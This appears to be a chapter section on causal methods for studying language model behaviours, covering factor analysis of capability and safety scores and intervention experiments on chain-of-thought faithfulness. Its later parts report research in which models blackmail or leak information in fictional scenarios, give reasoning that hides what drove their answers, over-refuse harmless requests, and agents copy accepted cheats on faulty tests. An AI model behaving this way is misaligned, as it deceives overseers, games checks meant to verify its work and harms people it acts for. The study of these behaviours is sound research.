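The CAN model has a single hidden variable, which Janzing and colleagues assume takes values along a line. A prompt can evoke several states in a language model, and these may affect two behaviours in different ways. For example, a model might flatter proud users in every respect, but defer to the claims of users who sound like experts while marking their essays more strictly:

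| The user sounds | Chance of agreement | Chance of a generous mark |
|---|---|---|
| Neither proud nor expert | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Proud | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Proud and expert | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the four kinds of opening are equally common and the model answers in separate contexts, agreement and generous marking are exactly independent, because pride contributes a covariance of 0.04 and expertise contributes −0.04. The two behaviours share two common causes, but a researcher who investigates only correlated behaviours would miss this pair. Comparing openings among users who sound expert, or among those who don't, would reveal the effect of pride, but only if the researcher had recorded how expert each user sounds.

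If the two contributions did not cancel exactly, the behaviours would be correlated, but the variation from expertise would look like noise that raises one rate while lowering the other. CAN requires the two noise terms to be independent, so it would probably find no model.

### Direct causation combined with a common cause

When both answers come from one conversation, a common cause and direct causation are likely to occur together. CAN generally finds no model for such a pair, while IGCI and the extension by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report at most one of the two influences.

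When a hidden common cause and direct causation are both present, someone who knows about only one of them can mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose an approval-seeking state is strong in half of the conversations. The model agrees with the false claim with probability 0.8 if the state is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The chance of a generous mark is 0.2, plus 0.3 if the state is strong, plus 0.3 if the model agreed. Generous marks then follow 74% of agreeing answers and 26% of the others, a difference of 48 percentage points. Changing the first answer from agreeing to not agreeing would lower the chance of a generous mark by 30 points. Someone who assumed only direct causation would expect a drop of 48 points, and someone who assumed only a common cause would expect no change.

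Separate contexts and repeated scripts can help tell the two influences apart. Methods that use changes in variance can also help, if their assumptions hold.

### Repeated runs are not independent samples

All of these tests treat the rows of the table as independent draws. A researcher can easily collect a thousand rows from a language model, but many of them may come from the same few prompts. Suppose the researcher runs 50 prompts 20 times each, and the model agrees with probability 0.8 for half of the prompts and 0.2 for the rest. Differences between prompts then account for 36% of the variance in agreement. The 1,000 rows give an estimate of the average rate of agreement about as precise as one from 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.36), or 128, independent rows.

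A test that assumes 1,000 independent rows will therefore often produce p-values that are too small. This may make unrelated behaviours appear dependent, or lead researchers to reject a correct causal model. Prompts that share a template can cause the same problem, even if each prompt appears only once.

One fix is to use one row per prompt, recording how often each behaviour occurred across that prompt's runs. This leaves 50 rows, and the noise in each rate again depends on the rate itself, so the researcher still needs a transform or more runs. Another fix is to keep all the rows but shuffle or resample whole prompts when calculating p-values. If several prompts share a template, the researcher should treat the template as the unit.

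| Assumption | How it fails for a trained model | Likely result | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is independent of the mechanism | Training shifts outputs towards higher reward, or fits the function to common inputs | IGCI may reverse the arrow | Choose prompts without regard to the model, which helps only for the step from prompt to output |
| Noise is additive | The sampler picks the highest noisy score, and the noise in a rate depends on the rate | No model fits, or the method picks a direction without justification | Use more runs and a variance-stabilising transform |
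| Unequal noise indicates direct causation | The number of runs determines the noise | CAN treats the more precisely measured behaviour as the cause | Subtract the known sampling noise |
| No selection | A filter or reward favours certain combinations of traits | Traits are dependent without a causal link, or training turns the dependence into a causal one | Keep rejected outputs, reweight gradual selection, or use Qiu and colleagues' method for strict filters |
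| There is one hidden cause on a single scale | A prompt evokes several states with different effects | No CAN model fits, or the correlation cancels out | Compare prompts that share all but one of the relevant features |
| The pair is purely causal or purely confounded | A state affects both answers, and the first answer affects the second | CAN gives no answer, and other methods report only one of the two influences | Use separate contexts, repeated scripts or changes in variance |
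| Samples are independent | Many rows share a prompt or template | P-values are too small | Use one row per prompt, or resample whole prompts or templates |

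## What can correlations among many behaviours show?

The statistical tests for two behaviours rely on assumptions about noise and mechanisms that training can violate. Measuring more behaviours provides another kind of evidence, because a single hidden common cause can produce only certain patterns of correlation among them. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, trace this approach to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated. He later attributed this to a stable trait, general intelligence or g. Psychologists revised the theory many times, but its basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

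### What a single factor predicts

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measures by a few hidden variables, called factors. With one factor, F, and every variable scaled to variance 1, the model is

Xᵢ = λᵢF + Eᵢ.

The loading, λᵢ, is the correlation between measure i and the factor, F. The noise terms, Eᵢ, are independent of F and of one another. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that this model separates the variance the measures share from the variance specific to each. If F is something real that influences every measure, it is a hidden common cause, and the model is a linear version of CAN with more than two measured variables.

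Suppose a researcher scores four behaviours in each of many conversations: agreeing with a false claim, marking an essay generously, complimenting the user and backing down when challenged. An approval-seeking state influences all four, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Two behaviours are correlated only through the state, so each correlation is the product of two loadings:

| | 2. Generous marking | 3. Compliments | 4. Backing down |
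|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2. Generous marking | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 3. Compliments | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four behaviours into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

The products must be equal because each contains all four loadings once. Two behaviours allow no such test, since many pairs of loadings produce the same correlation. Three behaviours have three correlations and three loadings, so the model can usually fit them exactly. Four behaviours have six correlations but only four loadings, which leaves two equations that the data can violate. These equations are rank constraints, which *Identification of nonlinear latent hierarchical models* (2023) lists among the principles for discovering hidden variables.

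Suppose that agreement also has a direct effect of 0.28 on marking. The other correlations stay the same if the state's total influence on marking, including the part that passes through agreement, remains 0.7. The direct effect then raises r₁₂ from 0.56 to 0.66 and the first product to 0.198. The other two products stay at 0.168, so the single-factor model no longer fits.

The test does not identify the extra link. A second hidden variable that influenced only agreement and marking could produce the same correlations. A link between compliments and backing down that raised r₃₄ from 0.30 to about 0.35 would also make the first product 0.198.

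Passing the test doesn't prove that the common cause is hidden, either. The three products would also be equal if agreement itself caused the other three behaviours and nothing else connected them. A researcher could notice this because the estimated loading of agreement would be 1, but measurement error could lower the estimate and make this harder to detect.

The test also needs a large sample. With 24 independent cases, the standard error of a correlation of 0.56 is about 0.14, so a rise of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires about 190 cases. This matters for studies that treat each language model as one case, especially because models with shared ancestry are not independent.

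*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* found an extra link of this kind. A single factor explained most of the correlation among benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but it did not fully explain the correlation between two of them, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The paper attributes the remaining correlation to both benchmarks' reliance on accurate recall of knowledge, which would be a second common cause.

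### A general factor without a common cause

Abilities that help one another can also produce a general factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe this mutualism model, which dates from 2006 and borrows its equations from ecology. For example, a larger vocabulary may help a child to reason, and better reasoning may help the child to learn words. Each ability, xᵢ, grows at the rate

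dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ.

The first term describes growth that starts at a rate set by aᵢ and slows as the ability approaches its own limit, Kᵢ. The second term adds help from the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ sets how strongly ability j helps ability i. People differ in their limits, but the limits for different abilities are independent, so no single variable makes a person good at everything.

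Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability. If there are four abilities and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.2, the solution is

xᵢ = [Kᵢ + 0.5(K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄)] / 1.2.

The sum of all four limits now appears in every ability. If the limits have equal variance, every pair of abilities correlates at exactly 2/3. The three products in the four-measure test are all 4/9, so the abilities pass. A factor analysis would find one general factor with a loading of 0.82 on each ability, although no common cause exists. Van der Maas and colleagues state the general result that a mutualism model with equal interactions implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

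An intervention would distinguish the two models. In the mutualism example, raising the limit of one ability by 1 unit raises that ability by 1.25 and each of the others by 0.42. In the one-factor model, raising one ability without changing the factor does not change the others.

Measurements over time can help too. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model explained these changes better than a model with a general factor. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

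Van der Maas and colleagues also discuss an older explanation, the sampling model, in which any two tests correlate because they overlap in the basic processes they draw on. The researchers think common processes, overlap and mutual help may all contribute to the correlations.

### Networks of yes-or-no behaviours

The same ambiguity exists for behaviours that are either present or absent. The Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism, links such behaviours directly to one another. Each behaviour, xᵢ, is +1 if present and −1 if absent. In the form that *Applying the Network Item Response Model to Student Assessment Data* (2020) gives, the probability of a whole pattern of behaviours is proportional to

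exp(Σ μᵢxᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. A higher μᵢ makes behaviour i more common, and a positive σᵢⱼ makes behaviours i and j tend to match.

Epskamp (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, explains that this model is equivalent to certain item response models, in which hidden variables determine the probability of each behaviour. The argument is short if every link has the same strength, σ:

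1. Each xᵢ² equals 1, so adding up xᵢxⱼ over all pairs gives half of (Σxᵢ)² minus a constant. The links therefore multiply a pattern's probability by exp(σ(Σxᵢ)²/2), apart from a constant.
2. For any number s, exp(s²/2) is the average of exp(st) when t comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting s = √σ Σxᵢ replaces the square with an average of exp(√σ t Σxᵢ).
3. For a given t, this exponential is a product of separate terms, one for each behaviour. The behaviours are therefore independent given t, and

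P(xᵢ = 1 | t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(μᵢ + √σ t))).

The links between behaviours have disappeared, and a hidden variable, t, now accounts for all of the dependence. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the distribution of t can have two peaks when the links are strong. If the links differ in strength, the equivalent model may need several hidden variables.

For example, let four behaviours each be present half of the time, with σ = 0.3 for every pair. All four are present or all four are absent in 52% of cases, compared with 12.5% if they were unrelated. The hidden-variable version gives exactly the same probability for every pattern, so even an unlimited sample could not tell the two versions apart. But if the links represent mutual influence, forcing one behaviour to be present raises the chance of each of the others from 50% to 74%, whereas the chance stays at 50% if t is a common cause.

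A network model that fits the data well is therefore no stronger evidence of direct influence than a well-fitting factor model is of a common cause. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) notes that network models can recover meaningful structure even when a common cause produced the data.

### Factors in benchmark scores

Many studies of language models report how much variance the first principal component explains. This component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. If all pairs of K measures have the same correlation, r, its share of the variance is

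(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

In the mutualism example, this share is 75%. A high share therefore mainly reflects strong correlations among the scores. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues' warning that any data set with only positive correlations will support a general factor model, whether or not a general factor exists.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across five benchmarks and the 19 models with complete scores, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He also analysed four benchmarks separately by release period. The formula reproduces most of his results from the average correlation alone:

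| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share predicted by the formula | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

Krakauer suggests the drop in the last period reflects specialised reasoning models, but says four models are too few to confirm this. He also gives several explanations for the correlations that don't require a general ability: later models are better at almost everything, models learn from overlapping internet text, and developers optimise for known benchmarks.

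Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, and calls this strong evidence for general capability. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, and up to two more are worth keeping. Model size could account for part of these factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Size, shared training data and skills that help one another could all produce the same factor, and the first two don't rule out the third.

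Jin and colleagues went further and inferred causal links between skills. In their data on 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the first three components explained 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance. They compared the descendants of four base models, assuming that the benchmarks reflect the same three skills in the same way for all four, but that the links between skills differ in strength. As in LinADMG, these differences help to identify the links. Jin and colleagues inferred that general reasoning influences instruction-following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics.

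The method controls for the base model but not for everything that happens afterwards. If some developers fine-tuned their models on data containing both instructions and mathematics problems, both skills could improve without either influencing the other. Jin and colleagues assume that each independent source of variation acts directly on only one skill, and allow only small departures from this.

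They also tested the second link by fine-tuning models on about 500 instruction-following examples. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. It stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B, although that model's instruction-following score rose from 12% to 50%. The researchers had predicted a weaker effect for the Llama models. They suggest that the gains may partly come from following the required answer format, in which case the two benchmarks partly measure the same thing.

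The first link is less certain because the factor for general reasoning changed when Jin and colleagues added two more base models. It became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following. The link from instruction-following to mathematics remained.

Correlated errors have several possible causes too. Kim and colleagues also analysed a larger leaderboard of 349 models, where two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing an architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 7. These and other features, such as size and accuracy, together explained only 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs. The analysis did not measure overlap in training data, which could account for some of the rest.

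### Factors in safety-related behaviour

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and the first component explained 60.2% of the variance. They call this a general alignment factor and suggest that training a model on one desirable behaviour may improve others.

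The correlations don't establish this. For the 19 models with a published capability score, the factor correlated with capability at 0.72, so just over half of its variance could reflect more capable models doing better. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may also apply similar training to many behaviours. A developer that invests heavily in safety could improve honesty and privacy separately, and the two would still be correlated across models. Petrova and Burden also treat self-preservation as an exception that may conflict with general alignment, but its loading of −0.11 is too close to zero to interpret with only 24 models.

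The general factor can split into several when a different set of measures is used. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a general "safety" score would combine a strength with a weakness.

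Even a single benchmark may measure several things. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that several dimensions predict models' responses to it far better than one dimension does. By contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that one dimension dominates refusals on another benchmark, MultiJail. It concludes that models refuse different kinds of harmful request mainly "through a shared mechanism".

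This conclusion confuses differences between models with how each model works. Suppose every model had separate mechanisms for refusing to help with weapons and with fraud. If more safety training strengthened both, a single factor would still explain the differences between models. A refusal mechanism that was identical in every model could not explain the correlation, just as a constant objective cannot. Van der Maas and colleagues make the same point about people, arguing that a general factor in test scores does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain. The MultiJail paper also cites experiments on models' internal activity, which are more relevant to its claim. Such experiments can also separate behaviours that seem to belong together. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), researchers steered sycophantic agreement and praise independently.

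The grader can also be a common cause. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.40 between penalties for sycophancy and for untruthfulness in 8,830 scored cases from Google's Gemini models. The same AI judge gave both scores in a single call, so a bad impression of an answer could have raised both penalties. The paper therefore treats the result as a pattern in one judge's scores and does not claim that sycophancy makes answers less accurate.

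One check is to repeat the analysis with different kinds of scoring. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity in 83 models, found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The share was 85.5% for tasks scored by AI judges and 73.6% for tasks scored by formulas. The judges therefore cannot be the only source of the factor, though they may have strengthened it.

Researchers can remove differences in size and ancestry by making many variants of one model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, using prompts, examples and further training to strengthen one trait at a time. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance in 19 traits, and the factors were nearly the same in all three models. One factor grouped power-seeking and narcissism with sycophancy.

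These factors could still come from the training examples. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that an example written to show one trait usually shows others too, so training on it may strengthen several traits separately. Fine-tuning also changed models in ways largely unrelated to the intended trait, and even neutral examples shifted some traits. The researchers reduced this problem by subtracting each method's average effect before the factor analysis.

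They also checked whether the effects were symmetrical. If fine-tuning worked only by moving a factor that two traits share, strengthening either trait should usually strengthen the other. But when the researchers fine-tuned on written examples, the effect of one trait on another only weakly predicted the reverse effect, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The correlation was 0.56 when they rewarded the trait through reinforcement learning instead. The apparent connections between traits therefore depend partly on how the researchers changed the model.

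## Do a model's outputs drive one another?

Correlations among behaviours rarely show whether one output influences another, but a researcher can often find out by changing the first output and checking whether the second changes. This is easy with language models because an output in the context is only text, which the researcher can replace before the model continues.

Many such experiments concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. The reasoning may produce the answer, or the prompt or an internal state may produce both. In the second case, the reasoning only justifies an answer the model would have given anyway.

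*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes two tests that later studies adapted. One stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer immediately. The other inserts a mistake into one step, lets the model continue from there and checks whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same in both tests, it may not depend on the reasoning.

### Four causal structures

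Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used interventions like these to assign a causal structure to each combination of model and task. To change the reasoning, they either supplied correct reasoning or corrupted the model's own, by replacing numbers in mathematical problems and negating the last third of the statements in logic problems. They also kept the reasoning fixed and changed the instruction that came with the question. They either reworded it, for example by asking the model to act as a chef or a detective, or added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If accuracy changed significantly, they inferred an influence on the answer:

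- **Causal chain:** the reasoning affects the answer, but the instruction has no separate effect.
- **Common cause:** the instruction affects the answer, but the reasoning does not.
- **Full connection:** both affect the answer.
- **Isolation:** neither does.

On school-level word problems (GSM8K), corrupted reasoning cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a misleading hint made no difference. On six-digit addition, corrupted reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but a misleading hint lowered it to 23%. Bao and colleagues therefore classified the word problems as a causal chain and addition as a common cause. In 65% of the addition problems, the model wrote faulty reasoning and then gave the correct answer, which supports this classification.

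The table shows the results for all four models. The last three tasks are sets of logic problems:

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Common cause | Full connection | Common cause | Common cause |
| Multiplication | Isolation | Full connection | Full connection | Causal chain |
| GSM8K | Full connection | Full connection | Causal chain | Causal chain |
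| ProofWriter | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection |
| FOLIO | Common cause | Isolation | Causal chain | Isolation |
| LogiQA | Common cause | Isolation | Full connection | Isolation |

These labels are rough, partly because statistical significance depends on the number of questions. With GPT-3.5's own reasoning held fixed, a misleading hint lowered its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on 600 ProofWriter questions, which was significant. The larger drop of 2.5 points on 204 FOLIO questions was not significant.

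The common cause in these results is also the instruction, which anyone can read. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model forms a hidden belief about the answer and then writes reasoning to explain it, but they did not measure such a belief. They also tested only what influences the answer, not whether the instruction affects the reasoning too, as a common cause must.

### Results for reasoning models

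Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied the method to five of these models and five ordinary ones. They found a causal chain in 63% of model-task combinations for the reasoning models and 30% for the ordinary ones. Among the reasoning models, the share was 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and 50% for three smaller models trained to imitate R1.

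A reasoning model often writes a long draft and then a shorter explanation for the user. When Fu and colleagues corrupted R1's drafts for multiplication problems, its accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.8%. Corrupting the explanation lowered it to 65.2%. But the draft may still have influenced the answer through the explanation, which the researchers kept fixed when they corrupted the draft. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests separately whether the draft's conclusion depends on its earlier steps and whether the answer depends on the draft.

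The label "causal chain" can also apply when the effect is small. On LogiQA, R1's accuracy fell only from 81% to 74% when the explanation was wrong. Both papers also label the same four older models on the same six tasks, but 7 of the 24 labels differ. For example, GPT-4 on GSM8K changed from a causal chain to isolation. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues tested only corrupted reasoning, while Bao and colleagues also supplied correct reasoning.

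*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems by inserting a plausible but flawed argument at the start of their reasoning. An output counted as faithful if the argument changed the model's later reasoning or answer, and if the model's output was consistent both with and without the argument. To count as consistent, a model that abandoned a line of reasoning had to say what was wrong with it. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent, so the reasoning may still have influenced the answer in many of these cases.

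Han and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can make models less faithful, whereas Fu and colleagues found that it strengthens the causal chain. Both could be true of the same model. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a model could keep reasoning after the flawed argument and recover from it without stating a correction. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the corrupted reasoning was already complete, and the model had to answer from it.

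Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a reason to leave out an obvious item from a list. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a thought about avoiding Einstein, either because he was human and the model hated humans (an extreme reason) or because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name (a mild one). They then asked the model why it had left him out. They used 50 such questions and sampled 100 responses per question in each condition:

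| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included the item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Included the item, mild reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Later admitted the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Later admitted the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

Text in the reasoning can therefore control the answer, even when the model's explanation does not mention it. But the inserted text was close to an order, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary reasoning steps influence the answer.

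### Changing the text or the internal state

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models lists of facts about made-up names and asked questions that required following two to six links. The models wrote down the name they reached at each step. When the researchers replaced one of these names in the text, the larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at the point where it had written the name with activity from a run with a different name. This had the same effect in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activity at a random point.

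Editing the text is the right intervention for finding out whether one output influences another, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that it overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Replacing internal activity tests a narrower claim about how that influence travels through the network. It also has limits, since replacing the activity for the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases.

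An internal state can also determine a model's answer before its reasoning begins, so that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five ordinary models on yes-or-no questions. They could usually predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The predictions were worse for logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy the most.

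They then pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often changed the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. The reasoning changed as well. For instance, one model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

So the internal state was a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, but the false reasoning may also have helped produce the answer. In some cases the model wrote only true statements and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, which is clearer evidence that the state influenced the answer separately from the reasoning. Cox and colleagues applied the push throughout the response, so their experiment cannot show how much the state before the reasoning mattered by itself. In a reasoning model, the same technique rarely changed the answer.

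In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which reasoning models settle on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, keeping only cases where the reasoning had clearly helped. The model's confidence often jumped at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

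They say the rest of the reasoning has little or no influence on the answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the text before a step largely determines both the later reasoning and the answer. But changing unnecessary text can still affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers in the later part of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the answer changed in 28% of runs.

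### When an edit leaves the answer unchanged

Reasoning can influence an answer even if editing the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, because the model may have corrected the edit or another sentence may have contained the same information. Bao and colleagues found that negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of the reasoning made little difference. When they swapped names or reordered the steps, the model typically ignored the altered text and started a new line of reasoning. They therefore chose to negate the last third, so their classification depends on an edit they selected because it worked.

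A model can also restore what a researcher removes. Suppose a step raises the chance of a particular answer from 20% to 80%. The researcher deletes the step, but the model writes it again in 90% of runs, so the chance of that answer falls only to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The step then appears to have an effect of 6 percentage points, although its real effect is 60 points.

In Cox and colleagues' results, the effect of editing a model's reasoning depended heavily on the edit. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on one task, which involved spotting anachronisms, substituting reasoning that supported the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers, even though the models could answer these questions without reasoning.

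Removing text also gives the model less computation before it answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore argues that a strong test of whether the text matters should keep computation fixed. If it does matter, changing a relevant step should change the answer, and adding the same amount of text without that content should not have the same effect.

### Resampling instead of editing

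Handwritten edits can differ from what the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead had the model continue many times from the same point, and selected continuations with the meaning they wanted. They tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. The added sentences expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other contexts had average effects near zero. Sentences resampled from the model had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail or exposure.

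Resampling works as a natural experiment. After a fixed piece of text, only the sampler's noise determines which sentence the model writes next, so

P(answer | earlier text, sentence) = P(answer | earlier text, do(sentence)).

The same equation holds for a handwritten sentence. The edit correctly measures that sentence's effect, but the result may not apply to sentences the model would write itself.

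This can reveal correlations that are not causal. In a test where a model evaluated job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a rejection 99% of the time. Macar and colleagues found that the sentence had a minuscule causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. In the running example, a researcher could similarly sample many first answers to the same false claim, separate those that agree with it from those that don't, and have the model mark the essay after each one. The two groups may still differ in wording as well as agreement.

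Because a removed step can reappear later, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, while statements of a plan had larger effects. The result for plans is partly due to selection, since a run in which the model never mentions a plan to blackmail was probably heading towards a different decision.

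They also traced how a hint in the prompt affects the answer. They used 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made the model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and gave the same model longer and longer pieces of it without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, so the reasoning made that answer more likely even when the hint was gone. However, they had chosen reasoning that led to the hinted answer, so some rise would be expected even if the hint had not caused it.

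### Can one agent's cheating cause another's?

Outputs can also influence other models that read them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out a task. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the faulty test, and an honest agent could report the fault instead.

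In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But the records contained the teammates' real submissions, so a problem that was easy to cheat on could have led several teammates to cheat independently.

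Vaid's controlled experiments remove this explanation by assigning what each agent sees. In one of them, the record contained between zero and three accepted cheats, with 78 agents per condition for each model:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

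Seeing a cheat therefore caused these models to cheat more, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer decided which code to accept, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission and to have learned from the code how to pass the test. They copied cheats written by other agents more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 cases versus 11 of 84), which is similar to Macar and colleagues' finding about unnatural text.

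The influence depended largely on the context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although the new record was empty, compared with 32% when the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also found a common cause of cheating that required no contact between agents. In the first round, when the team records were empty, 33% of agents cheated. He traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. An analyst who saw the agents' code but not their instructions could mistake the effect of this shared sentence for imitation.

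### Cheating among neighbours in a network

In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In every network, he set up one agent to cheat and 64 to be honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

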